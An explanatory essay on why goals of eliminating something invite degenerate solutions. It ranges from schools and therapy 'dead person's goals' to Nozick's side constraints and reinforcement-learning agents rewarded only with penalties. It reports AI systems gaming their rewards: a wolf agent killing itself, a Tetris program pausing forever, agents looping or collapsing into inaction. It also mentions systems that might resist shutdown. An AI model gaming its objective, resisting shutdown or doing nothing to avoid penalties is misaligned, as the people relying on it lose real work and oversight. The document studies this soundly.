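# Why goals of eliminating something invite degenerate solutions

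## What it means to aim at the absence of something

Many goals aim to reduce or eliminate something bad, such as deaths in surgery, errors from a machine, suffering among farm animals, or war. Such a goal is an elimination objective when it ranks outcomes only by how little of the bad thing they contain. Elimination objectives are popular for good reasons. People who disagree about what a good society looks like can often agree on what they want to get rid of, and harm is frequently easier to count than benefit. But the surest way to have none of a bad thing is often to have nothing that could give rise to it. This weakness has turned up separately in machine learning, medicine, moral philosophy, peace research and animal welfare.

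An imaginary primary school of 200 pupils had 50 playground fights last year. The governors tell the head teacher to minimise fights and give no other instruction. Extra supervisors would reduce the number to 20. Keeping pupils indoors at break would reduce it to 2, because a few would still slip out. Closing the school would reduce it to 0. Judged only by the number of fights, closing the school is the best plan and adding supervisors is the worst, even though adding supervisors is the only plan that lets children keep playing in the playground.

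Closure here is a degenerate solution, meaning an outcome that scores well on the stated goal but defeats its purpose. It is also a null solution, a degenerate solution in which nothing that could produce the bad thing is left or is done. Indoor breaks are degenerate but not null, because the pupils are still there and still have two fights.

There are four ways to reach a low count that defeats the purpose. The first is inaction. A school that has not yet built its playground can keep playground fights at zero by never building it. The second is incapacitation, which leaves people unable to act, as the indoor break does. The third is removal of the people involved, either by expelling pupils one at a time or by closing the school. The fourth is concealment, which keeps the bad thing out of the count. If teachers write up three fights in every five as "rough play", the log records 20 fights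 instead of 50, and governors who see only the log cannot tell this from a real fall to 20 achieved with extra supervisors.

A head teacher would not close the school to meet the goal, because a head knows what schools are for and supplies the missing part of the goal without being told. The main dispute about elimination objectives is whether the trouble lies in aiming at an absence or only in leaving a goal unfinished. Part of that dispute is a matter of arithmetic.

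### Sums, averages and the empty set

Suppose an outcome contains n people, and each person i accounts for an amount bᵢ of the bad thing, where bᵢ is never negative. The elimination objective is to minimize the total, B = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ. Removing person j and leaving everyone else unchanged gives a new total of B − bⱼ, which is lower than B, or equal to it if person j contributed nothing. Removing everyone brings the total to zero, and no outcome can score better because no amount is negative.

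Removing one person can increase the total amount of a bad thing, because the people who remain often change in response. If a school expels the one pupil who talks the others out of fighting, there may be more fights. If the bad thing is grief, losing one person may increase the total among those who remain. Removing everyone still brings the total to its minimum, because nobody is left to fight or grieve. This is true even if the first few removals increase the total, which is why critics of the aim of minimising suffering ask whether it would recommend destroying the world.

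If the goal is to eliminate playground fights, a full playground where nobody ever fights and a vacant lot both score zero, so the objective ranks them equally. In practice, the vacant lot has the advantage because pupils might fight. If each of 200 pupils has a 1 per cent chance of starting one fight this year, and otherwise starts none, the expected number of fights is 2, and it stays above zero as long as any pupil might start one. A vacant lot is certain to have no fights, and it usually costs less.

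Maximising a total of some good has the opposite bias. If each person enjoys an amount of the good that is never less than zero, adding a person who leaves the others unaffected never lowers the total, and the empty set gets the worst possible score. The results can still be absurd. A school that tries to maximise total hours of outdoor play has a reason to overcrowd, because 400 pupils who get 40 minutes each (about 267 hours) produce a higher total than 200 who get a full hour (200 hours). Although *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any goal defined by outcomes ends in catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough, a positive total of this sort does not make emptiness the best outcome.

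An average does not rise or fall merely because a group grows or shrinks, but a school can still lower its average number of fights per pupil by choosing which pupils to keep. Suppose five pupils started 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 fights, an average of 2. Expelling the pupil who started 7 lowers the average to 0.75. In general, removing a person with amount b from a group of n people with average A changes the average to (nA − b) ÷ (n − 1), which is lower than A exactly when b is greater than A. The school can keep expelling pupils who are above the current average until only the two who never start fights remain.

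An average of something good can likewise be raised by removing the people who are worst off. If three people rate their lives 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and removing the third person raises it to 8.5. Adding people can also improve an average. Admitting twenty infants who never fight alongside the original five pupils would cut the average number of fights from 2 to 0.4 without preventing any.

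### Why rewording the goal changes nothing

Stating the goal positively can help only if it changes how outcomes are ranked. Compare an island of 1,000 people, 10 of whom die in a year, with an island where nobody lives. The uninhabited island scores better on "minimise deaths", 0 against 10. It also scores better on "maximise minus deaths", 0 against −10. The two goals rank every pair of outcomes the same way, because making the number negative and changing "minimise" to "maximise" cancel out. "Maximise safety" has the same problem if safety means only the absence of accidents. "Maximise the number alive" is a different goal, and the inhabited island scores better on it, 990 against 0.

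Even so, "minimise deaths" and "maximise the number alive" are equivalent goals for some agents. If the 1,000 islanders are a fixed group, the number alive is always 1,000 minus the number of deaths. A doctor with no say over who arrives, leaves or is born can therefore treat the two goals as one. They differ for a governor who can deport the sick, because deportation reduces both deaths on the island and the number of living inhabitants. An elimination goal favours removing people only if the agent has some influence over who is counted.

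So the questions to ask of a goal are where its zero lies and whom it counts. Adding 1,000 points to the score of every outcome alters no ranking. Adding one point for every person in an outcome can alter it completely, because outcomes differ in how many people they contain. The school's options come out like this under three different scores, the first to be minimised and the others maximised:

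| Plan | Fights | Pupils at school minus fights | Pupils playing outdoors minus fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Extra supervisors | 20 | 180 | 180 |
| Indoor breaks | 2 | 198 | −2 |
| Closure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each score selects a different plan. Counting only fights selects closing the school. Adding a point for every pupil at school rules that out but selects indoor breaks, since a pupil kept in a classroom earns the same point as one playing football. The plan to use supervisors is selected only when the score credits outdoor play.

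That success depends on the weights. If each fight subtracts 11 points instead of 1, the supervised playground scores 200 − 220 = −20, while closure still scores 0 and is again the best plan available. The two plans tie at 10 points per fight. Adding something good to the score protects against the null solution only if the good outweighs the bad in the outcomes the agent can reach.

### The dead man test

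Psychologists can check for aims of this sort with a test proposed in the 1960s by Ogden Lindsley (1922–2004), an American student of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Lindsley wanted a way to decide what counts as behaviour, and his rule was that anything a dead man can do does not. Lying still and not shouting in class both fail the test, while putting up a hand passes. The rule suited Lindsley's work because he measured behaviour in responses per minute, and nobody can count how many times a minute a child does not shout.

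Therapists later applied the test to their clients' goals. It is now a teaching device in acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which trains people to live with painful thoughts and feelings while acting on what matters to them. In a passage in Praxis' *3 Dead-End Treatment Goals and How to Reframe Them*, the ACT trainer Russ Harris defines a "dead person's goal" as anything a corpse can do better than a live human being, such as never using drugs, yelling at the children or having a panic attack. The therapist's job is then to ask what the client would do instead, such as how they would interact with their children if they weren't yelling at them.

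Harris (2017), in *Establishing Behavioural Goals For Therapy*, accepts a negative goal as a starting point but wants it turned as soon as possible into a statement of what the client will do. Once client and therapist have a picture of the life the client wants, they can judge whether any action leads towards it or away from it, and "less anxiety" gives them no such picture. His second reason is that, according to ACT, the struggle to get rid of unwanted feelings is a large part of many people's trouble, and a therapist who agrees to "I want to stop feeling anxious" has agreed to support that struggle. Harris bases these arguments on clinical experience and ACT theory, not on a trial.

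*Do You Have Dead People Goals?*, a Mental Health @ Home blog post that takes its idea from Susan David's book *Emotional Agility*, makes a different complaint. A dead person will always beat a living one at "not being anxious", so anyone who adopts that goal is bound to fail and then feel worse. The reasoning is the same as for the empty school. Anyone who can feel anxiety has some chance of feeling it on any given day, so only someone who feels nothing can get a perfect score.

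The same post approves of "I am not going to drink any alcohol this week" because it is specific and achievable, while Harris lists "I want to stop using drugs" among the dead person's goals. A dead person could meet both goals equally well. The blog still seems right to accept the week without alcohol, because the test can show that a goal has a null solution but not that anyone is likely to take it. Someone who gives up drink for a week assumes they will be alive and busy with other things throughout. Harris's question about what the client will do instead is still worth asking, since it is hard to stay sober through an empty week.

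"The Dead Man Test: A Preliminary Experimental Analysis", published in *Behavior Analysis in Practice* in 2018 by the behaviour analyst Critchfield and a co-author, is a satire of an experimental study. It reports that three museum mummies were watched under three conditions and no behaviour was detected, and adds that the test still lacks validation because of the experiment's limitations. Critchfield (2024), in *A Thought for the Scary Season #3*, recalls thinking it overkill when the journal asked for a postscript explaining that the article was satire. Behaviour analysts then sent emails expressing embarrassment at having accepted the test without experimental proof. Another of Critchfield's "Dead Man" papers, also a Halloween joke, drew complaints that it encouraged people to dig up bodies.

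Neither joke is evidence against the test, which is a rule for sorting things, not a prediction. Critchfield's serious criticism is of articles that offer a plausible explanation of some part of human life from behavioural principles without specifying what evidence would prove it wrong. The advice about therapy goals is open to the same criticism. A trial could test whether clients do better when their therapists turn dead person's goals into living ones, but the corpse example, however clever, is not evidence that they do.

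### Goals and constraints

A corpse never assaults anyone, but that doesn't make "do not assault people" a bad rule. The rule is a constraint on what the agent itself may do, whereas an elimination objective gives the agent a total to reduce. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a work of political philosophy, contains the classic statement of this difference.

Utilitarianism, in its usual form, requires people to bring about the greatest total happiness. Nozick imagines a theory with the same structure whose goal is to minimise violations of rights. This "utilitarianism of rights" requires violating someone's rights whenever doing so reduces the total violations. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning part of a town. An official who punishes a person he knows to be innocent might calm the mob and so minimise violations in the society as a whole.

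The same reasoning supports incapacitation. Suppose the police expect a group of 10 people, none of whom has yet done anything wrong, to commit 12 assaults next year, and suppose that locking up an innocent person counts as much as an assault. A utilitarian of rights has to lock up all ten, because that replaces 12 violations with 10.

Under a constraint, the police may not lock up the ten, whatever those ten go on to do. Nozick's formula is to choose, among the acts that break no constraint, the one that best serves one's goal, if one has a goal. The constraint alone is easy to satisfy, because a police force that does nothing violates nobody's rights, but twelve people are then assaulted. Nozick accepts outcomes of this kind and needs the distinction between constraints and goals to defend them. He is answering the charge that people who favour a state that protects only those who buy its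 protection are inconsistent, because they care so much about rights yet leave some people's rights unprotected. He replies that they are consistent if their concern for rights works as a constraint on what the state does, though he adds that a consistent position may still be unacceptable.

He also anticipates the null solution. He remarks in an aside that we do not treat the non-violation of our rights as our sole or overriding good, because we would rather live in a desirable society where some of our rights are sometimes violated than survive alone on a desert island, where there would be no violations.

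Nozick considers the objection that, if violations are so terrible, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one in order to prevent several. He replies that people are separate. When one person loses so that others can gain, no larger being experiences both the loss and the gain; one person has been used for the benefit of others. He illustrates the point by rewriting Kant's constraint, "Always treat humanity as an end, never simply as a means", as a goal, "Minimise the use of humanity simply as a means", which would sometimes require us to use people in that way.

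This argument may not support an absolute constraint. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) praises Nozick's discussion as brilliant but faults it for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The criticism has force. The fact that people are separate is a reason to give great weight to not using them, but showing that nothing could ever outweigh that reason takes a further argument. Nozick himself declines to settle whether a constraint may give way to prevent a catastrophe.

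Designers of AI systems can discourage an act with a large penalty or block it outright. A reward is a positive number that a system is trained to accumulate, and a penalty is a negative number that it is trained to avoid. If a forbidden act carries a penalty of 100 but makes possible a later reward of 150, the system does best by committing the act, which leaves it 50 ahead. For this reason, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that blocking an action can work better than penalizing it heavily. The drawback is that a person has to understand in advance which actions lead to unacceptable results.

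In a footnote, Nozick considers closing the gap with an infinite penalty on one's own violations of rights, which no amount of preventing other people's violations could make up for. He thinks such devices "gimmicky", and the penalty has to attach to *my* violating rights, since the same penalty on anybody's violations would turn the constraint back into a total. Infinite penalties also cause problems under uncertainty. If every positive action carries some minute chance of breaking the rule, every one has an infinitely bad expected score, which leaves the no-op as the only option.

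Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude language models to behave, avoids that result by limiting its few absolute prohibitions to flagrant cases, in which the model knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely. The prohibitions are otherwise constraints of Nozick's type. Claude must never assist in an attack with biological weapons, but the prohibition does not require it to prevent such attacks. Anthropic concedes that the consequences can be unattractive, since Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's far more dangerous attack. But Claude can always obey every prohibition at once by refusing to act. This holds only because the list contains no duties to act, such as a duty to rescue people in danger, which a refusal could violate.

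Since doing nothing satisfies a list of prohibitions, a useful agent also needs a goal. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has to keep a house clean. It could do this by eliminating the inhabitants or by stopping them from coming in, so it also needs constraints against harming people or damaging their property. Those constraints clearly rule out killing the family. It is less clear that they rule out locking the front door while the family is at work, because being shut out of one's own house may not count as harm. Whoever writes the constraints has to anticipate this case.

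## Agents rewarded only with penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect the highest total. Training normally runs in episodes, which in a video game might last from the opening screen until the player wins, dies or runs out of time. An agent that receives only penalties has an elimination objective, because the highest total it can reach is zero. Ending the episode early or doing nothing will often bring it closer to zero than doing the task its designers intended.

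### Why the end of an episode counts as zero

An agent's score for an episode is the sum of its rewards, so nothing is added after the episode ends. Researchers often represent this as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every step gives zero reward, so that one formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on for ever. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that many methods of learning from demonstrations assume this zero reward, often without stating it. The assumption can affect the agent's behaviour, because zero is the best available reward if all the others are negative and the worst if they are all positive.

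Suppose a robot has to walk along a clifftop to a goal 20 steps away. Its designer wants it to hurry, so it loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Walking to the goal scores 10 − 20 = −10. The cliff edge is two steps away, and falling ends the episode with a score of −2, so a robot that maximises its score will walk off the edge.

The designer can change the robot's mind by adding the same amount to the reward for every step:

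| Reward per step | Walk to the goal | Jump off the cliff | Wander for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −2 | −100 |
| 0 (1 added) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 (2 added) | 30 | 2 | 100 |

Adding 1 point to the reward for each step removes the penalty for moving, and the robot heads for the goal. Adding 2 points means the robot earns a point for every step, so it scores more by wandering than by walking straight to the goal. If the episode stops after 100 steps, the best plan is to wander for 80 steps and reach the goal on the 100th, for a total of 110 points.

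Without a time limit, the robot may never finish. Most systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A robot one step from the goal gets 11 by finishing, 1 for the step and 10 for the goal. If it wanders forever instead, its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Wandering gives a higher total than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.91.

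Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes which episodes score best because long episodes collect it more often than short ones, just as awarding a point per pupil favoured a full school over an empty one. If all episodes had the same length, the constant would shift every total by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

The designer could instead keep the penalty of 1 per step and raise the reward for reaching the goal. Walking takes 18 more steps than jumping, so any reward above 18 makes walking the better plan. A penalty of more than 8 points for a fall would also work. The safe amounts depend on how long the task takes, however. If a rockfall lengthens the route to 30 steps, a reward of 19 leaves the walk with a total of −11, and the robot jumps again.

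*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a game researchers built to train a wolf to catch sheep. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to end its life by running into the rock.

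This game did offer a positive reward, and a competent wolf would have scored higher by hunting. But a wolf that spends 20 seconds on a hunt loses 2 points for time, so hunting scores better than going straight for the rock only if it succeeds more than one time in ten. A beginner may well succeed less often than that, and a wolf that goes straight for the rock gets no practice at hunting.

### Death in the theory of ideal agents

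The same reversal appears, in theory, in agents far more capable than the wolf. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI.

At each step, such an agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Martin and colleagues define death as the failure of the next percept to arrive. The agent's policy turns past percepts into actions, so the agent cannot act again if no percept arrives. AIXI's model of the world can represent death because it allows the probabilities of all possible percepts to add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die. For example, an agent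 that expects a green light with probability 0.6 and a red light with probability 0.3 gives death a probability of 0.1.

Death could also mean entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept. Theorem 5 shows that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, the missing-percept kind of death is equivalent to a permanent state like this with a reward of zero. The proof takes an environment with some probability missing and adds a new percept that has exactly the missing probability, carries a reward of zero, and repeats for ever once it has appeared. Because its reward is zero, the new percept adds nothing to expected reward, so every policy has the same value in both environments. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although nobody specified that value.

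An action that brings certain death is worth zero to the agent. Theorem 7 applies when no reward is negative. Some other action is then worth more than zero, so the agent avoids certain death. Theorem 8 applies when every reward is negative. Every action that leaves the agent some chance of living is then worth less than zero, so the agent chooses certain death if it can.

The two theorems cover only an agent that knows its true environment from the start, and only actions that kill it immediately and with certainty. Rewards must be bounded. Martin and colleagues also assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise all the actions would be equally good. Theorem 8 needs strictly negative rewards, because an agent that could live on without penalty would have no reason to prefer death.

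Neither result covers slow or uncertain deaths. An agent with positive rewards may accept a one-in-ten risk of death if the possible reward is large enough, and one with negative rewards may stay alive if dying would bring more penalty than living.

Adding a constant to every reward normally has no effect on an agent of this kind, because its task never ends and every policy collects the constant equally often. Death is an exception because its value stays at zero when the other rewards shift. It is therefore the worst outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0. The constant again has no effect if the designer models death as an explicit state and adds the constant to its reward too. For the clifftop robot, that would mean adding the extra point for every step after the fall as well.

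AIXI proper has to learn what its environment is like. Martin and colleagues prove that it becomes increasingly confident that it will survive whatever it does, even where the danger is real. Only its own death could prove it wrong, and it can't learn from that. An agent that wanted to die but kept surviving its attempts would presumably come to doubt that it could. Ordinary training doesn't have this problem, because when a robot falls off a simulated cliff, the training program records that the penalties stopped and starts another episode.

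Martin and colleagues suggest using Theorem 8 to address the worry, shared by many safety researchers, that a highly intelligent system would resist being switched off. A system built to seek its own death would instead destroy itself once it became competent enough, and nobody would have to specify a danger threshold in advance. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, since someone has to give it a way to die that harms nobody else. It would also do useful work only while it was unable to destroy itself.

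### Agents that finish too soon or never finish

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns by copying an expert, and its reward comes from a second network instead of a hand-written formula. This network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that the expert made a given move. The agent receives a higher reward for moves with a higher D.

Researchers have commonly used two formulas to turn D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that behaviour came from the expert, into a reward. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, and log D is never positive. Both rise with D, so they seem to reward the same behaviour, but the agent gets zero once the episode ends, which is worse than a positive reward and better than a negative one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the resulting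 faults survival bias, in which an agent with positive rewards keeps the episode going instead of completing its task, and termination bias, in which an agent with negative rewards ends the episode as quickly as it can.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already shown that much of an agent's behaviour can come from the sign of its reward alone. They trained a simulated one-legged robot, whose episodes end when it gets into a bad pose, using a discriminator that returned 0.5 for every move. The robot therefore received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a robot trained to copy the expert's moves directly. It collected more reward the longer it stayed upright, and staying upright was most of what it needed to learn.

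The same formula fails when the agent should finish. Jena and colleagues show why with an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert move and nothing for any other. An agent one move from the goal can make the expert move, receive R and stop, or it can alternate between a wrong move and a right one forever. Looping this way is worth R × (γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = R × γ ÷ (1 − γ²), which is more than R when γ is above about 0.618. At a typical γ of 0.99, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

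They then tried the formulas in five small grid worlds. In an empty room and in a room behind a locked door, an episode could end early only at the goal. The other three offered a wrong way out. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In another, the agent had to open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode either way. In the last, touching lava ended it. Jena and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times and tested it 20 times after each training, with these rates of success in per cent:

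| Task | Positive rewards | Negative rewards | Learned reward for ending | Rewards of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Locked door | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Red door among four | 0 | 93 | 26 | 97 |
| Red door, then blue | 0 | 83 | 70 | 91 |
| Lava | 0 | 85 | 76 | 97 |

Positive rewards failed almost completely, because the agents that received them kept going until time ran out. Negative rewards worked perfectly where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, and fairly well elsewhere. Using only penalties did far less damage in these tasks than using only positive rewards because the designers wanted the agent to finish quickly, and the discriminator still imposed larger penalties for moves unlike the expert's.

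Termination bias is clearer when every move carries the same penalty. With the discriminator fixed at 0.5, the agent in the four-door task went to the nearest door. It reached the red door about a quarter of the time during training, the rate expected by chance, and 38 per cent of the time in the final tests. In the task with a red door followed by a blue one, it never succeeded.

The column headed "Learned reward for ending" covers the fix that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed. They add a specially marked absorbing state to the end of every expert and agent episode, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. Ending an episode then earns reward if the expert's episodes end at the goal, but ending one by falling earns little if the expert never falls.

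Tests of the repair used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations and positive rewards, the arm learned quickly with the repair but failed completely without it.

However, the repair uses the same marker for every ending, so a discriminator cannot use the absorbing state to distinguish the goal from the lava. In the four-door task, the repaired agent scored 26 per cent, about the same as opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues reimplemented the method with a different learning algorithm for this comparison, which may explain some of the shortfall.

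Their alternative reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a move looks more like the expert's than not and negative otherwise. An agent that loops then loses as much on each wrong move as it gains on each right one. This reward did best or tied for best in all five grid worlds. But Kostrikov and colleagues had found a fault in the same formula in tasks where the agent is supposed to stay alive. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's moves from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents learn to end the episode before they learn anything else. All five grid worlds had a goal to reach, so this fault could not have shown up in them.

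### The Tetris program that paused

A program created by the computer scientist Tom Murphy avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game just before defeat and leaving it paused. Murphy reported the result in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), which he published on 1 April at a humorous conference, with a disclaimer that the work was entirely real.

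The program started from a short recording of Murphy playing a Nintendo game. It picked out the numbers in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tended to rise as he played, and treated a rise in those numbers as winning. Then it tried sequences of button presses on a simulated console and chose the ones that led to higher numbers. It played Super Mario Bros. well but Tetris very badly. In Tetris, the player packs falling blocks into complete rows and loses when the pile reaches the top. The program stacked the pieces badly, probably because the game gives a few points for each piece placed, and it never completed a row. When the next piece was about to end the game, it pressed pause, which avoided the loss.

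The program received no penalties, although its pause looks like the behavior of an agent punished for losing. It looked only for numbers that went up, so it could not represent the aim of a karate game where the player has to lower the opponent's health.

In his account of another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy explains that the program probably counts a paused game as modest progress, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising. The program paused Bubble Bobble for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its search found a promising sequence of moves, and then resumed and killed three monsters. Waiting was a sensible tactic there, but in Tetris the search never found a promising sequence.

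The Tetris agent was therefore pursuing a positively stated goal when it paused the game, a null solution reached through inaction. This resembles survival bias more than termination bias, because the agent kept the game from ending so long as continuing it brought small gains.

### The inaction trap

The clifftop robot received a penalty at every step and could stop the penalties only by ending the episode. If only particular bad actions are penalized, an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing (the "no-op" action) at every step, without ending the episode. The same applies to penalties for side effects and to a chatbot penalized for harmful answers but not rewarded for useful ones.

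Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use the term "inaction trap" for an agent's collapse into doing nothing when it is rewarded only with penalties. They study agents that make phone calls for people, for instance to settle a billing dispute with a bank. Such an agent should not call outside business hours, skip the bank's identity checks or keep calling someone who has asked it to stop. An agent rewarded only for settling the dispute doesn't learn these rules, and breaking them often makes a settlement quicker. Software can easily detect a forbidden call, but judging whether a conversation is making progress is hard. Li and Shi therefore want to use penalties, and they argue that the collapse into inaction comes from using them wrongly.

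The training method has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely in future and those that score below it less likely. Suppose four attempts all fail and incur 3, 2, 1 and 0 penalties, each worth −1. The average is −1.5, so the method discourages the first two attempts and encourages the other two, especially the one with no penalties. In that attempt, the agent may have worked carefully or done nothing. Both would get the same score, and doing nothing is much easier to learn.

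A reward for success separates them only if some attempts succeed. Li and Shi write the total reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the reward for the outcome, Φ is the score for the steps along the way and β is a weight. The variance of R within a group, which drives the learning, is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

If every attempt in a group fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero and the agent learns only from Φ. On a hard task, where nearly all early attempts fail, an agent can learn to do nothing even though success would be rewarded.

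Li and Shi trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks each step, and compared five ways of scoring its work. One of them only penalised steps that Lean rejected and gave no reward for a finished proof, so the model could avoid every penalty by attempting nothing. Under this scoring, the model's success rate collapsed to essentially zero in all three training runs, each of which used a different random seed.

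All three scores without penalties survived on every seed, including a crude one that gave credit for any valid step, useful or not. Adding credit for progress to the penalty rescued the model on one of three seeds, where it reached perfect success. Li and Shi warn that results at this scale are noisy, and they stand by only the pattern of which scores survive.

They draw four rules for designing penalties:

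1. Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to take no unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action, so that an agent penalised for calling before an identity check also earns something for doing the check.
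4. Make sure the agent can discover the correct behaviour and cannot fake it. Li and Shi add a few scripted examples at the start of training and phase out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably complies.

The first rule makes a penalty similar to one of Nozick's constraints, and the second adds a goal, which constraints alone don't provide.

In one experiment, an agent had to read a permissions file and request access before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely, because the agent never happened to read the permissions file, so it was never rewarded for doing so. After a single demonstration, it succeeded on every new example.

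The warning about faking comes from trials in which the model judged its own compliance. In one, the model caught every violation that a fixed rule caught, but about 6 per cent of the violations it flagged were false. Agents trained on its judgments never succeeded at the task. The paper calls the fixed rule decisive on every seed, but the average success rate with that rule was only 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47. One complete success and two complete failures would produce those figures.

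#### Fewer harmful commands

In simulated office tasks, agents had to follow rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Adding the full method's penalties, credits and demonstrations cut violations almost to zero, and success stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not simply become passive.

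Li and Shi then moved to TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types real commands into a computer. They penalised destructive ones, such as deleting a whole directory or a database. These are averages over five seeds for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Measure | With penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
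| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |

Violations fell to less than a fifth, while the agent did three times as much productive work. This is good evidence that the agent was not avoiding violations by doing nothing. The evidence that penalties leave success unharmed is weaker. The difference in success was well within the variation between seeds, but the model was too weak to solve more than about one task in eight either way, so its success rate had little room to fall. Li and Shi acknowledge this and call testing a more capable model an important next step.

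More activity also doesn't necessarily mean better work. When Li and Shi trained a larger model to repair software, productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 on one seed and 11.4 on the other, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs. They point out that part of the rise was to be expected, because the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. The fall in penalised behaviour is better evidence, since no credit directly rewarded it.

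The same problem appeared in a test based on airline customer service. When Li and Shi applied general rules of good procedure, such as confirming before making a risky change, the agent stopped making such changes within a few training rounds. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a booking before altering it, did not have this effect, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained on outcomes alone.

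This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main recommendation, to penalise breaches that don't affect whether the task succeeds. In the airline test, rules unrelated to success caused the collapse, while rules that helped the agent succeed did not. A designer following the four rules would still need to check that obeying a new rule does not make the task harder to attempt.

Li and Shi admit two further limits. People wrote the penalties by hand, using knowledge of each domain, and nobody has yet automated that work. None of the experiments involved live phone calls, which they designed the method for. They claim that the mechanism will carry over to such calls, but they don't claim that the numerical results will.

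### Turning penalties into rewards

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) removed penalties altogether, for a different reason. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, they trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work in lunar gravity. The robot had to bring its hand to a given position and angle without falling, slipping or overloading its joints.

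They enforced these limits with a method called Constraints as Terminations. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the method calculates a termination probability δ, which grows with the size of the breach. It multiplies the reward for that step by 1 − δ and reduces all later rewards in the same way. For minor limits, δ cannot exceed 0.25. When the robot breaks a serious limit, for example by falling over, δ is 1 and the robot receives no further reward.

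This deters breaches only if the agent has reward to lose. Engineers usually discourage waste with penalties, for example by subtracting points for the power a robot uses. Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 0.6 for power. A breach with δ = 0.25 cuts the task reward to 0.75, but it also cuts the power penalty to 0.45. The further the robot exceeds its limits, the more its penalties shrink, and at δ = 1 they vanish. Straining a joint also uses a lot of power, so the power penalty is reduced when it should be large.

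If the penalties outweigh the task reward, the effect is the one in Theorem 8. A step worth 1 − 3 = −2 improves to −1.5 with a minor breach and to 0 with a fatal one. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues base their argument on the shrinking penalty, not this extreme, but their solution addresses both. They replace each penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour. For power use ψ, the reward is exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. It is 1 when the robot uses no power, about 0.37 when ψ equals μ, and close to zero when ψ is several times μ. Since no reward is negative, a breach can only lower the score.

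In simulation, the trained robot placed its hand with average errors of 3.22 centimetres and 6.83 degrees. It never broke a serious limit, and it broke minor limits for as little as a tenth of the time that a robot trained without limits did. It was compared with robots trained under fewer limits or none, so the results test the limits rather than the switch from penalties to rewards, which is supported only by the algebra.

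Positive rewards bring back the opposite danger of rewarding inaction. A motionless robot uses no mechanical power and makes no jerky movements, so it earns the full reward for both, and only the larger reward for reaching the target gives it a reason to move. Delay is less of a problem here than in the grid worlds. Each episode lasts ten seconds whether or not the robot succeeds, and the robot keeps earning reward while its hand is on the target, so it earns more by getting there early.

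## Penalties for side effects

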